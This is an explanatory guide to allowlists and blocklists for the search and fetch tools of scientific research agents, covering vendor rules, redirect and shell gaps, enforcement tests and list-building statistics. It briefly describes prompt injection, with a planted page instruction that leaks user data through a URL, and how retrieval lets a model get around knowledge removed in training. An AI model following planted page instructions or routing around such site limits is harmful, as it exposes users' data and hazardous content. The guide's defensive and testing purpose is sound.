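# Approved-source lists and open-web blocklists for scientific research agents

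## What the two kinds of list do, and why research agents are given them

A scientific research agent is a language model that answers a research question by searching for sources and reading them, often over many steps. It uses a search tool, which returns results for a query, and a fetch tool, which returns the text at a given web address. The agent's operator can limit both tools with a list of sites. An allowlist names the only sources the agent may read, typically databases such as PubMed and the websites of scientific publishers. A blocklist names sources the agent may not read and leaves the rest of the web open. Entries are usually domains (registered names such as nih.gov) or hosts (individual servers under a domain, such as pubmed.ncbi.nlm.nih.gov).

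Operators use these lists for several reasons. The most important is to keep research agents away from hazardous content, meaning technical text that would help someone cause serious harm, especially with biological or chemical agents. A list that keeps out this content will usually keep out some useful science too, so choosing between the two kinds largely means deciding how much useful science to give up for more protection.

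### One question, followed through an agent

Suppose a public-health laboratory asks an agent which methods recover the most influenza RNA from wastewater. The model writes a query, and the search tool returns titles, addresses and short extracts. The model picks an address, and the fetch tool opens the page and places its text in the model's context, which is the text the model works from as it writes. The model may then look for a passage in the page, reword its query and search again. After enough rounds, it writes an answer with citations. OpenAI labels these actions "search", "open_page" and "find_in_page" in its web search tool. Developers can also ask the tool for every address the model consulted, which is often a longer list than the citations.

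An operator can apply a list of sites at two points in this sequence. The search tool can drop results from forbidden sites before the model sees them, and the fetch tool can block requests for forbidden addresses. The operator needs both checks because a model can take an address from a page it has already read and pass it straight to the fetch tool.

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) divides the work of a retrieving agent into four stages: formulating the query, retrieving documents, adding their text to the context, and generating the response. A site list affects only retrieval. It does not restrict what the user asks, and it cannot check the text of a page on a permitted site. To check that text, an operator needs a document filter, which examines each retrieved document before the model reads it, whatever site it came from. Other classifiers can screen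 the request or the finished answer.

### Opposite defaults

The two lists differ in how they treat a site that nobody has considered. Say a university group put its wastewater sampling protocol online last week. An agent with an allowlist cannot read it until someone adds the site, while an agent with a blocklist can read it immediately. The agent with the blocklist could also read a page of hazardous instructions posted the same day.

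Computer security has argued over these defaults for decades. The best-known polemic, *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005) by the firewall designer Marcus Ranum, puts "default permit" first. Ranum's example was early network managers who blocked a few risky services, allowed everything else, and then had to fix each newly found weakness before attackers used it. His second dumbest idea was "enumerating badness", or trying to list everything harmful in order to block it. He had about 30 programs installed on his own computer, while a typical antivirus package tracked more than 75,000 viruses, and he thought it absurd to maintain the longer list when the shorter one would do. He recommended "default deny", which permits only what people need.

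The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later formalized the idea in its *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015). The guide describes whitelisting, the older word for allowlisting, as technology meant "to permit known good activity and block all other". It also defines a graylist for items not yet established as benign or malicious, which an administrator might review one at a time.

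Ranum's case against blocklists applies fairly well to scientific reading, since nobody can catalogue every page of hazardous text on the open web any more than every virus. His case for allowlists applies less well because it assumes that a computer's owner knows which 30 programs the work requires. A scientist who could name the needed documents in advance would have little use for a search tool. The NIST guide calls whitelisting more practical on centrally managed machines with a consistent workload, which research questions do not provide, and recommends it most strongly where security outweighs unrestricted functionality.

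Software allowlists can also identify what they approve more precisely than domain allowlists can. Sedgewick and colleagues call a file's location "a very weak attribute" when used by itself, because any malicious file placed in an approved folder will then run. They prefer digital signatures combined with cryptographic hashes, which identify one exact file from one known publisher. Like an approved folder, an allowlisted domain admits every document that the publisher or repository hosts now or later, and an operator who approves a repository of several million papers has read almost none of them.

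Lastly, sorting programs into good and bad is sometimes hard in practice, but dual-use research (legitimate work whose results could also be used to cause harm) fits both categories. A computer virus has no legitimate use, whereas a sound virology methods paper can help both vaccine developers and someone planning harm.

### Three things a list may be meant to keep out

People propose source lists for quite different purposes, and a list that serves one may do little for another.

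One purpose of these lists is to keep out unreliable content, which can easily mislead agents. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers placed a single false article at the top of the search results in an artificial miniature internet. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and that of the older GPT-4o from 27.2% to 3.8%, although thousands of truthful articles remained in the index and the models could run unlimited searches. An allowlist of well-edited sources is a natural response, because it is harder for an outsider to get a false article into those sources.

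The lists are also meant to keep out text planted to steer the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. For example, a web page might contain an instruction to load an address that includes the user's private data, which the attacker then reads from the server's logs. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted sites isn't enough to prevent this. Many legitimate sites support redirects, so a link can start on a trusted domain and end on the attacker's server. Strict lists also produce so many warnings that users learn to click through them. OpenAI instead checks the exact address against an independent index of public web pages, and lets the agent load it automatically only if it is already in the index. OpenAI acknowledges that this check protects the user's data but gives no assurance about what the page contains.

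Hazardous content differs from false content and planted text in that the page may be both authentic and correct. The risk comes from the user, who may want the information for harm, or from whoever later gets hold of the agent's answer. Accuracy adds to the danger, since a correct protocol for a dangerous procedure is more dangerous than a wrong one. A site's good reputation is therefore very poor evidence that it holds nothing hazardous, though it is decent evidence against falsehood and some evidence against planted text. Much of the difficulty with allowlists for scientific agents comes from treating a source's reputation as though it settled all three matters.

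### Why retrieval matters even for a model trained without the knowledge

A developer might hope to avoid the problem by keeping the model from ever learning hazardous material. The main public test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text related to biological threats removed.

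The team built the filter's keyword list by using another language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on threat-related biology. The stricter version of the filter discarded any training document that contained two or more of these terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training corpus and 9.36% of those in a smaller corpus for the last phase of training. A milder version sent the flagged documents from the last phase to a text classifier, which restored nearly half of them. The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that uses harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately, without seeing the others. The team observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

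The effect of filtering also lasted when the team tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further, on threat-related text. It withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this training, more than ten times what earlier safeguards, added after training, had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this is still not a large amount of computation. They suspect that an attacker would have more trouble obtaining good hazardous text to train on.

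The researchers then supplied the missing information in context. They had a language model write a question about each of 1,000 biology abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer unaided but trivial with the abstract. With the abstracts in context, both the filtered and unfiltered models performed well. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, did impair a model's ability to use the abstracts. No model withstood the combination of fine-tuning and supplied text.

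The models in this open-book test were small, had no training in following instructions, and only had to pick out an answer in front of them. The result therefore does not establish that a filtered model could assemble a working plan from fifty papers. It does show that removing knowledge from training leaves the ability to read intact, which is enough to make retrieval a way around the removal. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) had predicted this on general grounds in *UnUnlearning*, because a model that can learn from its context can relearn what its developer removed, even if the removal was perfect. They concluded that developers would need to filter content as well. They also noted that a model that knows what a cat is, and what "big" and "striped" mean, can reconstruct the idea of a tiger without having read about one. This is a problem for anyone drawing up a list, because an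 agent could in principle derive a hazardous conclusion in the same way from documents that are each harmless.

Follow-up work in 2026 has mostly gone into making the ignorance deeper.

- Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), they found that filtering cut performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models, up to 1.8 billion parameters. The protein study itself measures the computing cost of restoring a filtered capability by fine-tuning.
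- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering and actively suppressed medical knowledge during training. Bringing a model of one billion parameters to the level of an unfiltered one then took over 20 times as many tokens of fine-tuning as after filtering alone.

All of this makes it harder to train the knowledge back into a model. But an agent can get the same knowledge far more easily by opening a web page, and greater resistance to fine-tuning does not prevent that.

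O'Brien and colleagues raise an objection to their own finding: a person who can give an agent a search tool could use the tool directly, so the agent probably adds little. That seems right when a single, easily found abstract holds the answer, but it is less convincing for a research agent, which is meant to save people the work of finding, reading and combining many sources. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss with web browsing to find out the worst it could do in biology. The resulting model still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of biological risk.

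How much retrieval adds depends on what the model already knows. In a comparison in *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026), which used questions about inertial confinement fusion, retrieved literature raised the mean score of the smaller model, Gemma 4, from 34.7 to 48.5 with one retrieval system and 49.4 with another. GPT-5.4 scored 63.2% without literature and 63.9% and 64.5% with it. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) collects similar gains from supplied knowledge. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, background notes raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 26.0% to 35.4%. None of these tests concerned hazardous subjects. If the pattern holds for those subjects, a source list matters most for a model that lacks the hazardous knowledge, and it can withhold little from a model that already has it.

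O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that a provider who keeps control of a filtered model could connect it to databases of dual-use knowledge for trusted users only. Whether a user gets the capability would then depend on which sources the model can read for that user.

Retrieval can also make models more willing to help with harmful requests, and a list seems to do little to prevent this. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared models with no retrieval, with Wikipedia only and with the open web. Retrieval improved answers but reduced refusals. On one benchmark of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini refused 96% without retrieval, 85% with Wikipedia alone, and 85% or 89% with the open web, depending on the agent software. Nawal and colleagues found that even pages arguing against a harmful act, or warning of its dangers, raised harmful compliance by 25% on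 average over the same models without retrieval. The harmful details came from the model's own knowledge, so blocking hazardous pages would not have removed them. Most of the models in both studies were small and open, though Nawal and colleagues saw similar patterns in several closed frontier models.

### Coverage and exposure

Two fractions make the trade-off concrete. Coverage is the share of the documents a task needs that the agent can reach under a given list. Exposure is the share of the hazardous documents in question that the agent can still reach. If N is the set of needed documents, H the set of hazardous ones and R the set that the list leaves within reach, then

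coverage = |N ∩ R| / |N|  and  exposure = |H ∩ R| / |H|,

where the bars count the documents in a set and ∩ marks those that two sets share. A good list has high coverage and low exposure.

In an example with invented numbers, the earlier wastewater question requires 20 documents: 13 journal articles, 4 agency reports and 3 protocols on laboratory websites. The operator is also worried about 10 hazardous documents, 6 of them journal articles and 4 on scattered websites. A blocklist includes the hosts of 3 of those 4, and those hosts have nothing the task requires.

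| Setting | Coverage | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 20/20 = 100% | 10/10 = 100% |
| Allowlist of journals | 13/20 = 65% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Allowlist of journals and agencies | 17/20 = 85% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Blocklist | 20/20 = 100% | 7/10 = 70% |

With these numbers, the journal allowlist gives up 35 points of coverage for exposure only 10 points below the blocklist's, because most of the hazardous documents are in journals. The allowlist would do far better if most of them were on obscure websites. The comparison therefore depends on where hazardous text is found, which is an empirical question. Overlap between the hazardous documents and those the task needs also limits how far any list can reduce exposure without losing coverage. If 2 of the 10 hazardous documents are among the 20 that the task needs, any list with full coverage has an exposure of at least 20%.

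Both fractions count every document equally, although documents are not interchangeable. If three articles describe the same dangerous method, blocking two of them cuts exposure by two thirds but protects nobody, because the agent can still find the method in the third. An agent with 95% coverage can still fail because it can't reach the one paper that reports the decisive measurement.

An operator choosing a list therefore has three drawbacks to weigh. The first is lost research capability, which coverage measures only approximately. The second is that someone has to decide what goes on the list and keep it current, and Sedgewick and colleagues warned that even software whitelists need dedicated staff. The third is that trusted sources still contain hazardous material. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, the filtered models got their answers from abstracts of biology papers, which an allowlist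 of scientific databases lets through.

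## How the domain settings work in search tools, and how to test them

An operator's list affects coverage and exposure only to the extent that the search and fetch tools enforce it. Developers enforce lists differently and often change their rules, so an operator should note the date of any rule they rely on.

### OpenAI and Microsoft

Developers use hosted models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. As of November 26, 2026, OpenAI let developers set up to 100 allowed domains or up to 100 blocked domains for its web search tool. Each entry is a domain name without "https://" and includes its subdomains, so nih.gov also covers pubmed.ncbi.nlm.nih.gov.

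The domain lists work only with the "web_search" tool in OpenAI's Responses API. The older "web_search_preview" tool has no domain filters, and neither do the search models in Chat Completions, an older interface that many programs still use. If an operator uses either of these older integrations, a domain list in the configuration file has no effect.

OpenAI's code example sets both lists in one request, although its "or" suggests that a request can carry only one. The example allows five medical sources (PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov and the websites of the World Health Organization and two US health agencies) and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. None of the blocked sites falls under an allowed domain, so the blocklist adds nothing, and the example doesn't show which list takes precedence when they conflict. An operator who wants to allow a large domain but block one host beneath it has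 to test the combination.

Two further settings matter for enforcement. A developer can turn off "external_web_access", which confines the tool to pages that OpenAI has already cached or indexed. Live access is the default, and the preview tool ignores the setting. Cache-only mode presumably keeps the agent from contacting outside sites during a task, but the agent can still read a hazardous page already in the index. The other setting is the "sources" field, which returns every address the model consulted. The field also lists OpenAI's live feeds for sports, weather and finance under labels such as "oai-weather", so a script that checks the log must handle these labels.

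Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, and its rules of June 10, 2026 are close to OpenAI's. The allowlist takes up to 100 entries, and Microsoft's code example again sets both lists. Live access is always off. An administrator can disable web search for every account in a subscription with one command, which is the simplest way to ensure that a forgotten project has no web access.

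Microsoft warns that its .NET and Java libraries have no ready-made field for blocked domains, although the service supports it. OpenAI notes the same omission in a comment in its TypeScript example. Developers have to add the field by hand, which is easy to get wrong because the library cannot check the spelling of a field it does not define.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Server tools*, a guide to the tools that the company runs for its Claude models, gave these rules as of November 23, 2026:

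- A request can contain allowed domains or blocked domains, but not both.
- An entry for example.com covers docs.example.com. An entry for docs.example.com covers only that subdomain.
- A search entry can include a path, such as example.com/blog, and then covers everything below it.
- An entry with a path never matches a fetch.
- A wildcard can stand in the path but not in the domain itself.

A list entry that includes a path works in search but never matches a fetch, which makes an allowlist too strict and a blocklist too loose. Suppose an operator allows only example.edu/preprints. The agent finds the preprints in its search results, but the fetch tool refuses to open them, and someone will notice. If the operator instead blocks example.edu/protocols, the protocols disappear from search results and the block appears to work. But the fetch tool will probably still open a protocol if the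 model finds its address somewhere else. An operator can avoid both problems by giving the fetch tool only whole domains or hosts.

Anthropic's rule on paths also seems to have changed during 2026. An earlier version of the fetch documentation, from when Claude Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's newest model, listed paths as supported. Either the tool changed or Anthropic corrected a mistake. An operator who wrote a list under the old rule would have had no reason to recheck it.

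Anthropic's *Web search tool*, dated November 28, 2026, includes details missing from *Server tools* that affect how an operator reads the results. It says that a request with both an allowlist and a blocklist fails with an error. A very long list can also make a search fail, though Anthropic publishes no maximum. A search that matches nothing returns an empty list instead of an error. If an allowlist removes every result, the model may therefore be unable to tell whether the approved sites have nothing on the topic or nobody has published on it. A research agent could then wrongly report that no literature on the topic exists.

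Anthropic's fetch tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's message or in earlier search results, so the model cannot use it to open an address it made up. As of August 2026, the tool returned the error code "url_not_allowed" when a page was outside the domain list, when the organization's settings forbade the page, when the address was on a private network, or when the site's robots.txt file (its instructions to automated visitors) disallowed the tool. The code alone therefore does not show whether the operator's domain list blocked the page.

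### Lists at more than one level

A university or company may set a list for everyone while individual developers set their own. The safe arrangement lets each level narrow access but never widen it. In September 2025 Anthropic stated that the domains in a request to its search tool could only further restrict the organization's list. *Server tools* does not restate this rule, so operators who depend on it should test it.

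Everruns' *Network Access Control*, the documentation of a small agent framework, spells out the logic more fully. It has lists at three levels: the software that runs the agent, the agent itself, and the single session. If A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the sites that each level allows, and B₁, B₂ and B₃ the sites that each level blocks, then the agent can reach

(A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ A₃) \ (B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ B₃),

that is, the sites that every level allows, minus those that any level blocks. If the organization allows nih.gov and who.int, and a developer allows nih.gov and example.edu, the agent can read only nih.gov. According to WiLine, a vendor that reviewed Amazon's web search for agents, Amazon combines its lists in the same way.

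Operators should check what each system does with an empty list. In Everruns, an empty allowlist means no restriction, but in the chat mode of Anthropic's desktop app, an empty list of allowed hosts means the agent can fetch nothing. Someone used to the desktop app could leave the Everruns list empty to block all access and accidentally open the whole web to the agent.

Some platforms also have a setting that controls whether web search is available at all, regardless of these lists. Google Cloud, which also hosts Claude models, turns off their web search by default for projects that belong to an organization. Requests that include the search tool fail until an administrator allows web search.

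A library can also offer a setting that doesn't work for every model. Posit's *tool_web_fetch* describes a function that gives Claude or Google's Gemini a fetch tool. The function accepts a list of allowed domains, but only Claude supports the list. A laboratory that switched from Claude to Gemini without changing the rest of its code would lose the protection.

### What a domain check does not see

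A domain check compares the domain name in a web address with those on a list. It can miss much of what happens before and after the comparison.

Redirects are the best-known gap, and they are common in scientific reading. A paper's permanent identifier, its DOI, is usually written as a link to doi.org, which redirects to the publisher or repository that holds the paper. If a tool checks only the first address, an allowlist that includes doi.org lets the agent reach every site a DOI leads to. If the tool checks each address along the way, the operator has to allow both doi.org and the publisher, or the agent will be blocked from papers it should be able to read.

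A careful fetch tool checks every address in a redirect chain. Docker's *Fetch Tool*, part of the company's kit for building agents, compares each redirect target with the same list and rejects a forbidden one before reading any data from it. The tool compares only the text of the host name and does not look up which server the name leads to, so Docker recommends a network-level block for operators who must keep an agent away from a particular server. Anthropic's desktop app, Claude Desktop, also checks redirect targets in its Chat mode and in Cowork, its mode for longer office tasks. The filtering rules for the search and fetch tools that OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic run on their own servers do not mention redirects.

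| Tool | Both lists at once? | What an entry covers | Redirect targets | Date of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, web search | Text has "or"; example sets both | Domain and subdomains; up to 100 entries | No rule given | Nov 26, 2026 |
| Microsoft, web search | Example sets both | Domain and subdomains; up to 100 allowed | No rule given | June 10, 2026 |
| Anthropic, web search | No, returns an error | Domain and subdomains, or a path | No rule given | Nov 28, 2026 |
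| Anthropic, web fetch | No | Domain and subdomains; never a path | No rule given | Nov 23, 2026 |
| Anthropic, Claude Desktop fetches in Chat and Cowork | Allowlist only | Host; wildcards for subdomains | Checks each one | Dec 2, 2026 |
| Docker, fetch | No, returns an error | Domain and subdomains | Checks each one | Undated |

Other tools with their own network access are probably a larger gap, since many research agents run code. Anthropic's *Tools*, which describes its hosted Managed Agents as of November 20, 2026, lists eight built-in tools, all on by default. They include web search, web fetch and a shell, which lets the model run commands on a computer. The domain lists apply only to search and fetch, so the operator has to limit the shell's network access separately or switch the shell off.

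Domain restrictions can cover some tools in a product and not others, as in Claude Desktop. In the edition that organizations connect to a model provider of their choice, the list of allowed hosts governs fetches in Chat and Cowork but not web search, according to Anthropic as of December 2, 2026. The model can therefore still read titles and extracts from unlisted sites. For example, if the operator uses its own search server, the app passes on up to 10 results with up to 600 characters of extract each, or 6,000 characters per search. In another description of the allowed-hosts setting, Anthropic also excludes web search, along with connectors (links to outside services).

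In the app's Code sessions, where the model writes and runs software, the same list approves hosts in advance but does not block fetches to other hosts. By default, the app does not ask the user before those fetches. On Windows, shell commands in these sessions run without a sandbox (an enclosure that limits what a program can touch) and can reach any host that the local network permits. So can some add-on programs on every system, which also run without a sandbox. An operator who needs a firm limit has to set it in the network's firewall or proxy (a server through which all the traffic passes).

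The protection a list gives also depends on who can edit it. Claude Science, Anthropic's product for researchers, sends network traffic from the model's code through a filtering proxy with a built-in allowlist. By default, each member manages the list on their own computer and can add domains, but an organization can take over the list for everyone. A list that users can extend still protects them from a careless agent or a planted instruction, but it does little to stop a user who wants hazardous content.

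Finally, a domain check does not detect where a text originally came from. A review article on a permitted site may quote a method at length from a page on a blocked site, and an agency report may reprint it in an appendix. The check correctly passes both documents because they are on permitted sites, so only a document filter could catch the passage.

### Checking the exact address

In its January 2026 post on link safety, OpenAI argued that trusted-site lists are weak because redirects can carry an agent off a trusted site, and because strict lists produce warnings that people learn to ignore. OpenAI instead checks the exact address against an independent index of the public web, built by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If the index already contains the address, the agent can load it automatically. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site or the user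 has to approve the link after a warning.

The reasoning is sound for private data, because a web address that a crawler found on its own is unlikely to contain a secret from somebody's conversation.

The check gives almost no protection against hazardous content. If a dangerous protocol has been on a public website for years, a crawler has probably recorded it. The new wastewater protocol in the earlier example might fail the check because the crawler has not reached it yet. If the agent is working unattended, nobody can approve the link, so the agent loses a harmless source.

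Anthropic's rule that the fetch tool opens only URLs already in the conversation has a similar purpose. The independent developer Simon Willison (2025) judged it good protection against common attacks that leak data through URLs, but called a strict allowlist "a much stronger mechanism". He was writing about data leaks, not hazardous content.

### A user's report of blocked sites in the log

A user on OpenAI's developer forum reported that a blocklist did not always work as documented, in a post titled *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*. The user sent 213 test requests to GPT-5.4 mini with the blocklist, asking for the "sources" field each time. Blocked domains appeared among the sources in 13 cases, or about 6%. The user had checked for obvious mistakes, confirming that the requests used the right tool and interface and that the list had fewer than 100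 entries, all in the right form.

The replies did not settle the matter. One person suggested that the service might filter results after retrieving them, or might treat variants of a host name differently. Another could not reproduce the problem, but confirmed that OpenAI's Python library omitted the blocklist field from its definitions, although the service accepted the field. The original poster reported that the count varied between runs, from 5 to 13 to 65, and was no longer sure what the "sources" field contained. The problem did not return when the poster reran the workflow two or three times.

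This remains an unconfirmed report from one user, who gave neither the real domain names nor the logs. If each run had about 213 cases, each with the same 6% chance of failing, nearly all runs would have between 6 and 20 failures, and a run with 65 would practically never occur. So either the runs differed in size or content, or something changed on the service between them. The omission in the library does not obviously explain the varying counts, since a library that dropped the list from every request would be unlikely to produce a count as low as 5.

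It is also unclear whether the model read the blocked pages. OpenAI defines the sources as the addresses the model consulted, but a blocked address could appear in the log without the page's text reaching the model if the service recorded addresses before filtering them. A test can distinguish these cases if the blocked page contains a phrase that exists nowhere else.

### A test procedure

An operator can test enforcement with harmless pages, because a domain check depends only on a page's address. The most useful pages are on two sites the operator controls, one allowed and one forbidden for the test. Each page should contain its own nonsense phrase. Search tools may take a while to index new pages, so the operator may also need established public pages for the search tests.

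1. **Run everything without a list.** Every test page should load. A page that fails at this stage is useless for the test, because its refusal later would prove nothing. Anthropic's fetch tool, for example, cannot read pages that a browser has to assemble with JavaScript, and it rejects addresses longer than 250 characters.
2. **Turn on the list and test search.** Use queries that returned the forbidden pages in the first step. Look for their addresses in the log and their phrases in the answers.
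3. **Test fetch separately.** Put each address in the user's message and ask the model to open it. This avoids a false pass in which the fetch tool refuses only because the address is new to the conversation.
4. **Try the awkward entries.** Include a subdomain, an entry with a path, and a permitted page that redirects to a forbidden one. Anthropic has also advised developers to test names that contain look-alike letters from other alphabets, and to use plain ASCII names in their lists where possible.
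5. **Test the agent's other tools.** If it can run code, ask it to download a forbidden test page from the shell.
6. **Check that allowed pages still load.** A tool that refuses everything would pass all the other steps.

The log has to record every address, including those the final answer does not cite. With OpenAI's tool, this means requesting the "sources" field. In newer versions of Anthropic's search tool, the model can write code that sorts through results before they enter its context, and a developer can choose to leave those results out of the response. Leaving them out saves space but removes the evidence, so testers should keep the default. Logs from search and fetch tools may miss traffic from the shell, so the operator has to record that traffic at the proxy or firewall.

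Testers should also save the request as their software actually sent it, which is the quickest way to find out whether a library dropped or misspelled the list. They should read the body of each response too, because Anthropic's service reports a refused fetch inside a response with a success status code. A script that checks only status codes would count the refusal as a loaded page.

Anthropic's fetch tool may return a stored copy of a page, so a tester who has just changed a page or its redirect should turn off caching when repeating the test.

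### What a clean result proves

Suppose the agent tries to reach forbidden pages 200 times and fails every time. The true failure rate of the list could still be above zero. If each attempt has a probability p of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

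For n = 200 this gives 1.49%, and dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. Seeing no failures in 200 trials therefore rules out a failure rate above about 1.5% at 95% confidence.

An upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate may not be low enough. At that rate, an agent that tried 50 forbidden pages during a long project would have about a 53% chance of opening at least one. To lower the bound to 1%, a tester needs 299 trials without a failure, and to lower it to 0.1%, about 3,000. Each tool also needs its own trials. If 100 of the 200 trials tested search and the other 100 tested fetch, the bound for each tool is about 3%.

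The assumption that the tests are independent is more doubtful than the arithmetic, because many faults are not random. A misspelled entry fails every time, and 200 successful tests of other entries will not reveal it. Each entry therefore needs at least one test, which is manageable for a list of 100. Other faults may come and go with the state of the service, as the forum user's counts suggest. Two hundred requests in one afternoon could all happen while the service is working well, so it is better to spread them over several days.

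A test result also applies only to the versions tested. By March 2026, Anthropic had released four dated versions of its fetch tool in about six months. An operator should repeat the test whenever the model, the tool version, the software library or the list changes. A short monthly run with one trial per entry is also sensible, because a hosted service can change without a new version number.

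## Building an allowlist for a scientific field

The reference lists of recent review articles are a better starting point for an allowlist than an operator's memory because they record what specialists in the field had to read. From them, the operator can work out which hosts the agent needs and how much each one adds. An allowlist written from memory is quicker to produce, but it will probably favour famous journals and omit the servers that hold the articles.

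### From reference lists to hosts

1. Sample references. Gather reviews from the last two or three years on the kinds of question the agent will face, and draw a few references at random from each.
2. Find the hosts that hold each full text. Crossref, the non-profit organization that registers DOIs for most scholarly publishers, has a form that turns a pasted reference list into DOIs. Follow each DOI to the end of its redirects and note every host on the way. Then look for free copies in archives and preprint servers.
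3. Rank the hosts. Start with the one that holds the most sampled references, then keep adding whichever host covers the most references still missing.
4. Plot cumulative coverage against the number of hosts.
5. Cut the list where further hosts add too little to justify checking them.
6. Record why each remaining host is on the list.

Step 2 takes the most care. Crossref's form finds journal articles, books and chapters, but many agency reports and laboratory protocols have no DOI, so someone has to look for them by hand. An operator who leaves them out of the sample will end up with a list of journals and overestimate its coverage.

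Counting hosts is also safer than counting publishers' names. Van Bellen, Alperin and Larivière (2025), in *Scholarly publishing's hidden diversity*, had to reconcile 73 variants of Elsevier's name in their bibliographic data. A publisher may also use several hosts. Springer Nature has journals on nature.com, link.springer.com and biomedcentral.com.

Many papers are available from more than one host, so the ranking in step 3 counts only references that are still missing. If a free archive already covers half of a publisher's sampled papers, adding the publisher's host gains only the other half. This "greedy" method does not always find the best list, but it always covers at least 63% (1 − 1/e) as many references as the best list of the same length, and usually far more.

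The table shows hypothetical results for the wastewater laboratory from the earlier example. The sample has 600 references, 10 from each of 60 reviews, and 30 of the references are not online.

| Hosts, in the order added | References newly covered | Cumulative coverage | Cumulative share whose full text the tool could open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 132 | 22% | 9% |
| 2nd | 84 | 36% | 17% |
| 3rd | 60 | 46% | 27% |
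| 4th to 10th | 126 | 67% | 38% |
| 11th to 25th | 78 | 80% | 47% |
| 26th to 50th | 50 | 88% | 52% |
| 51st to 90th | 40 | 95% | 56% |

The last column is lower because of paywalls and blocked crawlers, and it is the better guide to what the agent can read.

### Where to cut, and how far to trust the curve

In this example, the last 40 hosts supply one reference each. They raise coverage of this sample from 88% to 95%, but most of that gain would disappear with a new set of reviews. The chance that the next reference comes from a new host is roughly the number of hosts seen once divided by the sample size (the Good–Turing estimate), which here is 40/600, or about 7%. A list of all 90 hosts would therefore cover about 88% of a fresh sample.

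The operator might reasonably stop at 50 hosts, then check the remaining 40 for any, such as a national health agency, with documents that exist nowhere else. It is also worth testing the finished list on references from reviews that weren't used to build it.

The estimate has a margin of error too. For coverage p measured on n references, with m drawn from each review, the 95% margin is about

±1.96 × √( [1 + (m − 1)ρ] × p(1 − p) / n ),

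where ρ measures how much references in the same review resemble one another. If ρ is 0.05, which is an assumption, the 80% figure for 25 hosts has a margin of 3.9 points. Had the same 600 references come from only 12 reviews, the margin would have been 5.9 points. An operator with limited time should therefore take fewer references from more reviews.

The record for each entry can be short, but it should give the exact host name, the number of sampled references it covers, who approved it and when, whether the agent can open full texts there, and whether outsiders can post material there. The last item is easy to forget, but a publisher's host may also carry readers' comments or unreviewed preprints.

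### A five-site biomedical list

OpenAI wrote the five-site allowlist mentioned earlier for a question about treating diabetes with semaglutide. The entries are pubmed.ncbi.nlm.nih.gov, clinicaltrials.gov, www.who.int, www.cdc.gov and www.fda.gov. The list is sensible for that question because the agent can find abstracts of the main trials, the trials' registrations and the agencies' public guidance.

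An allowlist containing only PubMed's host would be a poor one for a scientist who needs details, because PubMed holds mainly abstracts. Its sister service, PubMed Central, holds full texts, but its host, pmc.ncbi.nlm.nih.gov, is not a subdomain of PubMed's and so falls outside the list. A PubMed record usually links to the publisher's page and, if there is a free copy, to PubMed Central, but the agent can't open either link.

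The three agency entries have a similar weakness because each begins with "www". In its rule on subdomains, OpenAI does not specify whether the tool ignores a leading "www". If the tool does not ignore it, the list leaves out the WHO's document repository at iris.who.int, the CDC's journal *Emerging Infectious Diseases* at wwwnc.cdc.gov, and the FDA's database of approved drug labels at www.accessdata.fda.gov. The drug labels would matter even for the semaglutide question. Listing who.int, cdc.gov and fda.gov instead would avoid the problem.

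The wastewater question from the first section required 13 journal articles, 4 agency reports and 3 laboratory protocols. Suppose PubMed has an abstract for every article and all 4 reports are on the listed hosts. Coverage is then 85% (17 of 20) if an abstract counts as reaching the article, but 20% (4 of 20) if the agent needs the full text. Here the agent needs the full text because abstracts rarely give the sample volumes, filters and extraction steps that determine how much RNA a method recovers.

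An operator could replace the PubMed entry with ncbi.nlm.nih.gov, which covers both PubMed and PubMed Central. That would also admit everything else on the domain, including GenBank, a public database of genetic sequences that includes many pathogen genomes. Adding pmc.ncbi.nlm.nih.gov as a separate entry is narrower and works just as well for articles.

Even then, the agent would get full text for a minority of papers. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) reports that Europe PMC, which has much of the same content, holds 11.9 million full-text articles and 40.7 million PubMed abstracts, or about 29 full texts for every 100 abstracts.

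### A hundred entries and thousands of publishers

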